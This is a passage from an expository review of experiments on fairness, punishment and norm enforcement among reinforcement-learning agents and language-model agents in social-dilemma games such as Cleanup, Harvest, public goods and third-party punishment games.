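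An agent that had contributed more than its partner punished the partner with a probability of one-tenth of the difference. The fine was 3 tokens, so each token the partner withheld added 0.3 to its expected fine but saved it only 0.25. On average, the lower contributor therefore always gained by contributing slightly more. Making the fine probabilistic mattered because these learners improve in small steps. If every shortfall brought a certain fine, an agent that contributed 2 tokens to its partner's 8 would still pay 3 tokens after raising its contribution to 3. The increase would leave it 0.25 tokens worse off, so it would learn not to contribute more.

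In the main experiment, a third of the agents always contributed 10 tokens, a third began at zero and a third began at about 7. The average contribution rose to about 9. It came closer to 10 when agents could also replace a neighbour that contributed less than they did with one of that neighbour's neighbours. Without any agents that always contributed 10, the population settled at about 7. Punishment based on comparison could raise contributions to the level of the highest contributor but no further, because agents that contribute the same amount, even nothing, have no difference to punish.

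De Jong and Tuyls show that a graded fine can teach simple learners to contribute. However, the agents learned only how much to contribute, while a fixed rule determined when they punished. They could not learn to leave punishment to others, so the second-order free-rider problem never arose.

### Inequality as an added reward

In all of these games, an agent chooses either a single number or the name of a processor. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind tested agents that had to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to do so. They placed five agents in a simple video game, where the agents moved around a grid, saw only the area near them and earned rewards by collecting apples. Each agent learned by reinforcement, using its own neural network.

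Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares what players have earned when the game is over. In a video game, rewards arrive at different moments, so an agent that eats an apple is ahead of its neighbour for an instant and behind when the neighbour eats one. Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving each player *j* a running total in which older rewards count for less:

*eⱼ*(*t*) = *γλ* · *eⱼ*(*t* − 1) + *rⱼ*(*t*),

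where *rⱼ*(*t*) is the player's reward at step *t* and *γλ* is a fixed number below 1. If *γλ* is 0.9, for example, an apple adds 1 to the total when the player eats it, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. If the neighbour eats an apple one step later, the gap between them is 0.1 instead of 1.

The agent then learns from a reward that subtracts a charge for inequality at every step:

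*uᵢ*(*t*) = *rᵢ*(*t*) − *αᵢ* / (*N* − 1) · Σ max(*eⱼ*(*t*) − *eᵢ*(*t*), 0) − *βᵢ* / (*N* − 1) · Σ max(*eᵢ*(*t*) − *eⱼ*(*t*), 0),

where *N* is the number of players. This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with running totals in place of final earnings. The researchers describe the *α* term as a simple model of envy and the *β* term as a simple model of guilt.

The strongest results came with an *α* of 5 and a *β* of 0.05. This *β* can be far smaller than the 0.6 that a free rider needed in the four-player game because these agents are penalized at every step until the gap fades. If an agent that is ahead of all the others eats another apple, the extra penalties add up to *β*/(1 − *γλ*). With a *β* of 0.05, this total is 0.5 if *γλ* is 0.9, and 1 if *γλ* is 0.95, which cancels the value of the apple. Estimates of *α* and *β* from experiments on people therefore cannot simply be copied into agents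 of this kind.

Hughes and colleagues used three small two-agent games to check that the added reward had produced the intended traits. In one, an agent could press a button to send all its uneaten apples to the other. In another, an agent with twice as many apples as its partner could press a button to give the partner more without losing anything itself. Agents with the *β* term pressed these buttons significantly more often than ordinary agents, which behaved as selfish players would.

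In the third game, the poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer agent's remaining apples. Agents with the *α* term pressed it, although they gained no apples. The richer agent had merely started with more and had not broken any rule. A dislike of being behind can therefore lead an agent to attack others for being lucky as well as for cheating, but only attacking cheaters helps cooperation.

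Hughes and colleagues give three reasons not to reward each agent with the group's total. An agent rewarded for its teammates' work may learn to do nothing, its own contribution becomes harder to separate from theirs as the group grows, and the total may be unavailable for privacy reasons. The privacy objection also applies to their own method, which shows every agent the running reward totals of all the others.

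### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the traits in two intertemporal social dilemmas, which are games where selfish behaviour benefits the individual immediately but harms the group later.

Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow in a field, but waste keeps accumulating in a separate river, which slows their growth and eventually stops it. Each game starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so somebody must clean the river before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples. Each agent does better by staying in the field as long as others clean, but if they all stay there, no apples grow.

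Harvest is a problem of restraint. There is nothing to clean, and apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby:

| Apples left within two squares | Chance of regrowth at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

Each game lasts 1,000 steps. An agent gains by picking every apple it can reach before the others do, but a patch that loses all its apples stays empty for the rest of the game.

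To confirm that the two games were dilemmas, the researchers made some agents cooperate or defect and compared their earnings. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to cooperate.

Agents in both games can also fine one another with a beam. A hit costs the user 1 and the target 50, and a miss costs nothing. Ordinary self-interested agents had this option too, but they did not reach good outcomes for the group in either game. The two forms of inequality aversion had almost opposite effects:

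| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead | Large improvement, but most of the group needed the trait | Small improvement when all five had the trait |
| Dislike of being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent among five |

When all five agents in Cleanup disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high without heavy losses to fines. An agent that is ahead can reduce its discomfort by leaving the field to clean the river, which gives the others more apples to eat, and it soon learns this by trial and error. A fine is less informative in this game because it makes eating apples less attractive but does not show the agent that it should go to the river.

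In Harvest, agents need to avoid taking too many apples, and a fine teaches this well because it can come right after they do. A dislike of being ahead is a less reliable signal because who is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be at the time. This dislike may penalize an agent that harvests responsibly, or fail to penalize one that empties a patch along with everyone else.

### Why one agent could police four others

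Fehr and Schmidt's model explains why a lone punisher could work in Harvest. In the four-player game, where a punisher gave up 1 to take 3 from the target, punishing alone never increased the punisher's utility. With a fine of 50 in a group of five, a punisher who gives up 1 closes its gap with the target by 49 and falls 1 behind each of the other three players, so its total shortfall decreases by 46. Dividing by 4, the number of other players, and multiplying by an *α* of 5 gives a utility gain of 57.5 in exchange for the 1 given up.

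More generally, if each unit spent removes *k* from the target, a lone punisher benefits only when

*k* > (*N* − 1)(1 + 1/*α*).

With five players and an *α* of 5, *k* has to exceed 4.8. Hughes and colleagues' fine is more than ten times as strong.

This calculation assumes that the target is at least 49 apples ahead. Running totals in Harvest will usually differ by much less, and a fine can remove only the gap that exists. If the other three players are level with the punisher, fining a target that is 4 apples ahead reduces the total shortfall by 1. This lowers the charge for inequality by 1.25 in a single step, which is already more than what the punisher loses by fining. Fining is therefore worthwhile for this agent even when the gap is fairly small.

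The same fine is a powerful deterrent. An apple is worth 1, so taking one is a losing choice if the chance of a fine is above 2%. One agent therefore does not have to catch every offence by the other four to deter them.

Each punishing hit destroys 51 units of the group's reward, while a spot with three or more apples nearby can regrow an apple at most about 50 times in a whole game. Hughes and colleagues report that fines consumed a huge share of what the agents gathered. They call the result "grossly inefficient" and say it resembles the losses in experiments on people. The groups still did better than ordinary agents, which ruined their own food supply.

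One possible reason for the waste is that fining relieves the punisher's envy whether or not the target changes its behaviour. Suppose again that *γλ* is 0.9 and a neighbour eats an apple at every step. The neighbour's running total is then about 10. A fine reduces it to −40, and the neighbour needs about 15 more steps of uninterrupted eating to bring it back above zero. For most of that time, the punisher is not behind this neighbour even though the neighbour is taking as many apples as before, which would not satisfy an agent that cared about protecting the apples.

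The success of one agent in a group of five therefore depends on this particular fine as well as on the agent's aversion to inequality. If punishers had to give up one unit of reward to take three from the target, a lone agent in a group of five would have no reason to punish under the formula. A designer who controls the rules could make fines as strong as those in Harvest, but every mistaken fine would then take away a lot of reward.

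### A signal that has to arrive on time

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalty for inequality, so that agents received it some time after the event that caused it. With the delay, the dislike of being ahead no longer helped in Cleanup, and the dislike of being behind no longer helped in Harvest.

Learning agents have trouble connecting an action with consequences that come much later. An agent that picks every apple in a patch gains now, but the loss appears gradually as nothing grows back. By then the agent has taken many other actions, and the learning algorithm cannot easily identify which one caused the loss. Taking too much puts the agent ahead of the others immediately, so a penalty for inequality provides an early signal of harm to the group.

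A delayed penalty loses this advantage and may even discourage useful behaviour. If an agent eats too many apples and then goes to clean the river, a late penalty arrives while it is cleaning and could teach it to clean less. Similarly, an agent that becomes envious long after its neighbour has overharvested may fine the neighbour while the neighbour is behaving well.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people foresee the consequences of their choices, and a dislike of inequality changes which consequences they prefer. In Cleanup and Harvest, the dislike also makes up for a lack of foresight. An agent that could predict the collapse of a patch would need less of this help, but it would still have a reason to free ride whenever others bore most of the loss. Its dislike of inequality would then have to outweigh the gain it expected from free riding.

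### Exploitable agents and untested environments

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, which is why cooperation in Cleanup needed a group in which nearly every agent had the trait. A dislike of being ahead does nothing to stop a selfish agent that stays in the field while others clean. The *β* term penalizes guilty agents for any lead over one another, but not for being behind the selfish agent. A company that entered a selfish agent into such a system could profit from the other agents' cleaning.

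The dislike of being behind is harder to exploit, but it did not help in Cleanup, and in Harvest it protected the apples by destroying much of the reward. A designer would have to know which kind of dilemma the agents face before choosing a trait, and real tasks may require both active work and restraint. Hughes and colleagues mention that the designer must also choose the right mixture of agents, especially in games where players naturally earn different amounts. Their agents also respond to outcomes rather than predictions, so in a very random environment they may treat bad luck as unfairness.

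The researchers offer a rule for predicting which trait will help. In a simplified model, free riders earn *d* in the short term and cooperators earn *c*, with *d* greater than *c*. If *x* of the *N* players cooperate, a free rider's average lead is about (*d* − *c*)*x*/*N*. Guilt therefore grows with the number of cooperators and is weak when there are almost none. It should help when agents learn some cooperative behaviour early on, as in Cleanup, where no agent can eat until at least one cleans. Envy and punishment should help when agents learn to defect first, as in Harvest, because punishers then have defectors to fine.

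This rule fits both games, but the researchers devised it to explain those same results. A proper test would use the rule to predict outcomes in new environments, preferably with weaker fines and larger groups. Without such tests, we cannot safely assume that the results from Cleanup and Harvest hold elsewhere. It would also help to vary punishment and inequality aversion separately, since work such as Dasgupta and Musolesi's *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (2025) examines how punishment itself affects learning agents.

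Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequality aversion would emerge if learning agents evolved. In *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette (2013) found that it could evolve in a mathematical simulation of the public goods game. Their earlier simulation had given every agent in a population the same fixed aversion, but in this one the agents began purely selfish, and a dislike of being worse off than others became dominant and remained stable.

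That result makes the trait look less like an artificial addition that selection would soon remove. But it does not show that agents like Hughes and colleagues' would evolve the same preference, because the agents in this model did not have to learn to move around, clean a river or manage a supply of apples. Also, the preference that took over was the dislike of being behind, which was wasteful in Harvest and useless in Cleanup. Engineers who want agents to clean the river may still have to build in the dislike of being ahead.

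## Simulated agents that learn to punish one another

Envious agents like those that protected the apples in Harvest will attack a neighbour for being lucky as well as for taking too much. In the early 2020s, researchers tried the more direct approach of giving learning agents a way to punish and a reason to punish particular acts. Such agents don't need to care about equality or see what others earn, but something has to determine which acts count as offences. It could be the harm an act causes or whether the group punishes it.

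### Practice on a harmless taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents learn to enforce a rule. They trained populations of 12 agents, with eight playing at a time, in games of 1,000 steps. The agents gathered berries of 24 colours, and each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it could not easily learn which one had caused the loss.

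The researchers could make a colour taboo. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, although it could not see this mark itself. Any agent could hit another with a punishing beam at a cost of 20 points, but hitting a marked agent earned 35 points back:

| Agent hit | Punisher | Agent hit loses | Group loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Gains 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Unmarked | Loses 20 | 35 | 55 |

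Punishing a marked agent was worth almost as much as four berries, but an agent gained points from punishing only if more than 57% of its hits landed on marked agents. Eating a taboo berry earned 4 points and a fine took away 35, so eating one lost points on average if the chance of a fine was above about 11%.

Some populations had no taboos, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a third set had that taboo and a second one on a harmless berry. The researchers call the second taboo a "silly rule" because it protects nobody.

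Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, because a fine could then follow soon after they ate the berry. Groups with a taboo also earned more than groups without one, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Adding the silly rule doubled the number of forbidden colours, yet agents with both rules later ate fewer forbidden berries in total and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that groups with the silly rule earned more than groups with only the useful taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth (*p* = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two differences remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

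This happens because enforcement and compliance are different skills. Chasing and hitting a marked agent works the same way whatever the agent ate, but avoiding a taboo berry requires recognising its particular colour. A second taboo produces more marked agents early on, so all the agents get more practice at punishing. Once they punish reliably, agents quickly learn which berries to avoid.

To check this, the researchers placed trained agents in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Those trained with the silly rule punished the marked agent more and were more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). The correlation was weaker among populations with both taboos (−0.39, *p* = 0.15). The comparison between conditions is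 good evidence that the silly rule helped, but the evidence that it helped through practice is more indirect.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the work, describes another benefit. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, which lost the group 55 points each time, but populations with both taboos did not. The overall gain in earnings was temporary, though, possibly because the group kept losing points by enforcing a rule that had no use. Removing the silly rule once agents had learned to punish might avoid that loss, if they did not then forget how to punish.

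These results are weak evidence about cooperation. As Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, the berries were plentiful, so the agents faced no social dilemma. An agent that ate poison harmed only itself. The punishment was not altruistic either, because a punisher with good aim gained more than it lost.

The agents also punished one another for being marked rather than for causing harm. Nothing about a marked agent showed whether it had eaten a poisonous berry or a harmless one. Köster and colleagues write, "Agents learn to punish any behavior for which social punishment is rewarded." If a designer marked agents for helping one another, the others would presumably learn to punish helping just as readily.

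### Learning a norm by watching others punish

In the berry experiment, the environment identified the offenders. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed that identification in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents learn what behavior the group punishes by observing the punishments, and then join in punishing it.

The agents share a public record of punishments but not their rewards, which avoids the privacy problem with Hughes and colleagues' inequality-averse agents. This design could also let people take part. In the researchers' example, human drivers can honk at a self-driving car as they would at anyone else, but they cannot broadcast how satisfied they are with their journey.

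Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, it can fire or hold back. The record treats firing as disapproval and holding back as approval. For each of these occasions, every agent learns what the potential punisher saw, *c*, and what it did, *z*, which is 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability Ψ(*c*) that the group would punish in that situation. Training reduces the average error over *M* occasions,

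*L* = −(1/*M*) · Σ [*z* · log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) · log(1 − Ψ(*c*))].

If the group did punish, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The classifier therefore improves by matching what the group does, and the formula contains no term for whether the act hurt anyone.

The agent is also rewarded for agreeing with its classifier. It gets a bonus of *α* for firing when Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5 and a penalty of *β* for firing when Ψ(*c*) is lower. (These are not the *α* and *β* of Fehr and Schmidt's formula.) In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus. An agent that doesn't fire gets neither, so a second-order free rider misses the bonus but isn't penalized.

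Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games that require agents to agree on a goal as well as work for it. One is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which no apples grow if agents clean both kinds equally. In the other, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green, so none prefers blue.

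Groups with the classifier earned more than groups of ordinary learning agents in both games. In the berry game, a single colour covered more than half the field on average. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the higher earnings did not come from less punishment. The targets changed, and agents that planted the dominant colour became less likely to be hit than those that planted another colour or only ate.

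But some groups settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and punish those that plant nothing, their classifiers learn to approve of blue, and the habit strengthens itself. A simplified calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that berries grow in proportion to their colour's share of the field, that an ordinary berry is worth 1 and a preferred one 2, and that everyone eats whatever grows:

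| Field | Relative growth | Average value of a berry | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All red or all green | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under a blue norm, the group would earn more than twice what it earned with no norm, but a third less than under a red or green one. Agents that enforce the blue norm make everyone better off than they would be without a norm, but also prevent a change that would benefit half of them and leave the rest no worse off. We should expect outcomes like this if punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

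Adding a dislike of inequality could make matters worse. In a blue field, everyone gets the same reward from a berry, but in a red field, the agents that prefer green fall behind. If those agents disliked being behind, they would rather keep the field blue than switch to red. The two traits in the engineering proposal could then together preserve the least productive of the three norms.

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps because, when the classifiers kept learning in the cleaning game, earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish why. Agents may have kept hitting cooperators by accident until the classifiers learned to recommend it, or the classifiers may have forgotten how to treat offences that no longer occurred. Freezing the classifiers prevents both problems, but if circumstances change, it leaves the agents with an outdated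 idea of what the group disapproves of.

The classifier also depends on visible cues. In both games an agent's colour showed what it had last planted or cleaned, and grey usually meant that it had been eating instead. Free riders outside a game would not be marked this way. The public record was less essential. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than ordinary agents, though not as well as those with the full record.

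### Paying agents to punish

Both designs reward agents for punishing the right targets. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether agents would learn to punish those targets at a loss to themselves. Their populations of five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Depending on the version, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), agents in other pairs (third-party punishment), or both. In some versions they could also choose their partners by reputation. Cooperating raised an agent's public score by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1, while punishing a defector added 2 and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3.

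Punishing was unusually expensive. A punisher gave up 10 points to take 3, but got some of the 10 back if the target had defected. The researchers tried two sizes of refund:

| Punishment | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a defector, refund of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Of a defector, refund of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Of a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

With the refund of 7, no population learned to punish or to cooperate. Partner choice and reputation made no difference, although a punisher's better score could have attracted more partners. A reputation worth more than 3 points to its owner might have changed this result. With the refund of 12, every population learned to cooperate. These agents, trained on their own rewards, learned to punish for profit but not altruistically.

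Among the populations that did cooperate, more punishment did not mean more welfare:

| Punishment allowed | Cooperation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | Lowest | Highest |
| Third-party only | Higher | Lower |
| Both | Highest and fastest | Lowest |

At first, agents limited to direct punishment defected often and punished cooperators freely, and this lasted for more than a hundred episodes. They met so many defectors that they had plenty of opportunity to learn whom it was beneficial to punish, and they eventually stopped punishing cooperators. Third-party punishers made the population cooperate so quickly that they may have met too few defectors to learn this, and they went on punishing some cooperators, at 13 points a time. This explanation fits Köster and colleagues' result, since in both cases agents that met more offenders became more accurate punishers.

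Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each version the information that suited it best, so agents in the third-party versions could see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, but agents in the direct versions could not. Some of the difference in cooperation may therefore come from what the agents knew rather than from who punished them.

The environment labelled defectors as fair targets and rewarded agents for punishing them, so these agents were again enforcing a definition that someone else had supplied. Rewarding punishment also gives the punisher an interest in defection continuing, since an agent that earns 2 points for each defector it punishes earns nothing from punishment once everyone cooperates.

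### Limiting who may punish

A designer can also reduce waste by restricting the right to punish. One simulation tested this with 50 agents that lived on food arriving at random places. An agent could give 5 units of energy to a poorer neighbour at a cost to itself of 6. Sharing still helped the group, because agents burned energy much faster when they had a lot of it. Agents gained a reputation by sharing, and others were more likely to share with those who had a good one. Punishing cost 1 unit and took 5 from the target. The simulation compared reputation alone with four ways of adding punishment, and measured the average energy of the agents:

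| Who may punish | Little food | More food | Plenty of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 138 | 204 | 270 |
| Anyone (unrestricted) | 131 | 166 | 216 |
| Only agents with a better reputation than the target (legitimate) | 149 | 193 | 258 |
| Anyone, with costs and fines shared among all agents (cooperative) | 154 | 199 | 263 |
| Outside enforcers, who punish the worst reputation nearby (delegated) | 149 | 199 | 266 |

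Unrestricted punishment came last every time, and more than half of it was antisocial. Each of the three restricted or shared forms beat reputation alone when food was scarce, but none did when food was more plentiful. Cooperative punishment did well even though the same proportion of it was antisocial, because the energy taken in fines went back to the group. In the unrestricted and legitimate versions, that energy was lost.

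Except under delegated punishment, each agent punished its richest neighbour if the wealth gap between them was large enough. It could therefore punish a neighbour that was rich only because food had landed nearby. The legitimate rule stopped agents from punishing anyone with a better record of sharing than their own. This added a crude test of conduct to punishment otherwise based on wealth, and it saved the group a good deal of energy in all three environments.

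### Refusing help

Agents can sanction a free rider without giving up anything themselves by refusing to help it. Suppose that helping takes *c* from the donor and gives the recipient *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. An agent that refuses to help a known free rider keeps *c*, while the free rider goes without *b*. A second-order free rider therefore saves nothing by leaving the sanctioning to others. The group still loses *b* − *c*. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, one refusal leaves the group 4 worse off, the same loss as from one punishment point at the one-for-three rate.

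But a justified refusal looks the same as selfishness unless others know why the agent refused. The reputation system needs a norm for judging such cases. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, describe four well-known ones, which give the donor a good or bad reputation according to what it did and to whom:

| Norm | Helped a good agent | Refused a good agent | Helped a bad agent | Refused a bad agent |
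|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a free rider damages its own reputation, so it has a reason to keep helping free riders. Under simple standing and stern judging, the refusal does not damage its reputation. This difference could partly explain why studies seem to conflict. Dasgupta and Musolesi found that reputation without punishment was not enough to make their agents cooperate, but an agent's reputation score fell every time it defected, even against a defector. In the food-sharing simulation, where refusing to share did not lower an agent's reputation, reputation alone worked well when food was plentiful.

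Smit and Santos studied populations divided into a majority and a minority group. A norm can apply one row of the table to help within a group and another to help between groups. Each row covers four cases with two possible verdicts each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible norms. Norms that treat the groups differently risk discrimination of the kind already seen in online marketplaces. They cite a finding that Airbnb hosts, who can see guests' ratings and photographs, accepted guests with distinctly African American names 12% less often.

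Sanctions that require little sacrifice do not make the agents better judges of harm. The agents refuse to cooperate with anyone who has a bad reputation, and a norm can give an agent a bad reputation for helping a member of the other group whose reputation is good. Smit and Santos found that changing how a norm judges help within and between groups can lead the population to either fair or unfair cooperation. They also found that if the majority refused to cooperate, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that refused did not have the same effect on the majority.

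They used mathematical analysis to identify which combinations of norms and behaviour would be stable, then tested whether reinforcement learning agents could reach them. The agents could learn to cooperate fairly, but under fewer norms than the analysis suggested, and they cooperated less on average. When help brought only a small benefit, they reached fair cooperation only if some agents were cooperative from the start.

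## Language models in fairness and punishment games

Reinforcement learning agents start with no concept of fairness and learn by trial and error whether punishing others increases their reward. Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many opinions about justice and revenge and published accounts of the ultimatum and public goods games. If this training has already made the models averse to unfairness, engineers may not have to build in that aversion.

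Some early results suggest that language models have humanlike preferences for fairness. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) cites work by Leng and Yuan in which GPT-4 was charitable when it was ahead of another player and envious when it was behind, the two forms of inequality aversion in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The paper also cites an experiment in which an older OpenAI model played the ultimatum game much as people do, almost always accepting half of the money or more and almost always refusing a tenth or less.

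Both findings concern a player's own share, so they leave open whether a model would punish unfairness towards somebody else.

### Punishing unfairness towards strangers

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people in a third-party punishment game. The agents were based on four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers created the agents by giving each model the profiles of 1,017 of the human participants, one profile per agent.

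In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer had 10 points and could pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The price varied from 0 to 9 points, and the recipient kept the same share either way.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. In a situation where people would punish 20% of the time, o3-mini would punish about 75% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 92%.

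People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models mostly left an equal split alone, but their punishment jumped at 16:14 and then stayed high all the way to 20:10. Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not predict this. For an observer who pays *c* to punish when the recipient got *r* points, punishing changes utility by

5*α* − *α*(*r* − 10 + *c*)/2 − *β*(10 − *c*)/2 − *c*.

Each point that the divider withholds from the recipient adds *α*/2, so the step from 15:15 to 16:14 matters no more than the step from 19:11 to 20:10. An agent that followed the formula could still switch abruptly from accepting to punishing, but the switching point would depend on the cost of punishing. With an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.6, the split would have to become 2.4 points more unequal to justify each extra point of cost. The models behaved more as if they had a rule to punish every unequal split.

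Under such a rule, if punishing a 16:14 split costs 5 points, it destroys 21 of the 40 points that the three players hold, although the divider kept only one point more than half. Liu and colleagues estimated how much each of four factors (the split, the price of punishing and two measures of reported emotion) contributed to predicting a player's decisions. The price accounted for about 31% of the total contribution in people and between 11% and 28% in the models, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher.

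People also had little at stake, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan and punishing could cost them at most 0.09 yuan a round, but they still punished less as the price rose. A model loses only points, which are numbers in its prompt, so its punishment is "altruistic" only within the rules of the game.

### Reported anger

Before and after each decision, the players reported how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100. The models generally reported stronger feelings about unfair splits than people did. Negative feelings were much more closely correlated with punishment in o3-mini (−0.73) than in people (−0.19).

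Liu and colleagues then removed the questions about emotion from some sessions. Both people and models punished more when they had to report their feelings, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. The researchers call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models. They also argue that the link between emotion and punishment is not merely inherited from the training text.

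The experiment shows that asking about emotion changes the model's decision, but not that the model feels anything. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it. Once the conversation includes a report of strong displeasure, the model is more likely to choose punishment, because in human writing, people who say they are outraged often go on to punish someone. A model that had learned only this pattern, and had no internal state resembling anger, would produce the same result.

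Asking about emotion may also draw attention to the unfairness of the split. To check whether using the reporting grid was enough to increase punishment, Liu and colleagues had some people use it to answer an arithmetic problem instead. People punished more after reporting emotion than after doing arithmetic. But that comparison involved only 142 people, and arithmetic could have distracted them from the split. A better control for models would be to ask them to rate how unequal the split is, without mentioning feelings.

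The agents' profiles also complicate the results. Each contained a real participant's score on a questionnaire about how indignant they feel when others suffer injustice, so the prompt itself mentioned indignation. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test without profiles, the models behaved less like people.

These agents punished more or less often depending on whether someone had asked how they felt, which makes their punishment hard for other agents to predict. This matters even to an engineer who only wants an agent to punish reliably and doesn't care whether it feels outrage. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for emotion-related activity inside the models, which could show whether anything in a model plays the role of anger when nobody asks about its feelings.

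### Whether models' punishment produces cooperation

Punishing unfair strangers helps a group only if its members then behave better. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this as part of SILICA, a benchmark that puts groups of agents through classic experiments and compares the results with published human data. It covers 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

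The public goods game had the same basic rules as Herrmann and colleagues' version. Without punishment, eight of the 11 models with complete results began by contributing close to the human average of about half their tokens. People's contributions usually decline over time, but of the 11 models, seven increased their contributions, three kept them exactly the same and only one reduced them.

The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The largest fall was 0.53 of the endowment, or almost 11 tokens. In the typical model, agents punished in nearly every run, spending a median of 2.5 tokens per agent per round. Each token spent removes three more, so punishment at this rate destroys 10 tokens per agent per round, while full cooperation adds only 12.

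The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions tended to fall (rank correlation −0.84). Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change. This correlation across 11 models does not prove that punishing caused the decline. Agents may also have spent more because falling contributions gave them more players to punish.

The benchmark also left little room for improvement in five of the 11 models, which were already contributing at least 89% of their tokens by the last round without punishment. This may help explain why the models did not show the benefit seen in people, but it cannot explain why contributions fell.

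A working draft by Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, avoids most of this problem because its agents had more room to improve. Teo used six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). He gave them Herrmann and colleagues' game and compared average contributions in the last round:

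| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

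In Teo's study, punishment slightly lowered final contributions at every size, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments Teo uses for comparison.

The last column suggests one reason. A positive number means that players who contributed more received more punishment, which discourages the contributions that punishment should encourage. Three of the six model sizes showed this pattern clearly. The largest model punished low contributors more, as people usually do, but this accurate targeting was not enough to raise its contributions either.

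Revenge often motivates people who punish contributors, but it doesn't seem to have motivated the models. The punishment they received in one round hardly predicted how much they gave out in the next. The 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models targeted high contributors from the first round, before any player had been punished. They may have been punishing whoever stood out.

Teo also renamed the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" without changing its effect. No name consistently led to higher or lower contributions, so the word "punishment" does not explain the decline.

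Teo warns that the pattern of targeting varied considerably between wordings and needs replication. The software also recorded a decision as zero punishment whenever it could not find a number in the model's reply, so the models punished at least as much as the figures show.

### Choosing a group that can punish

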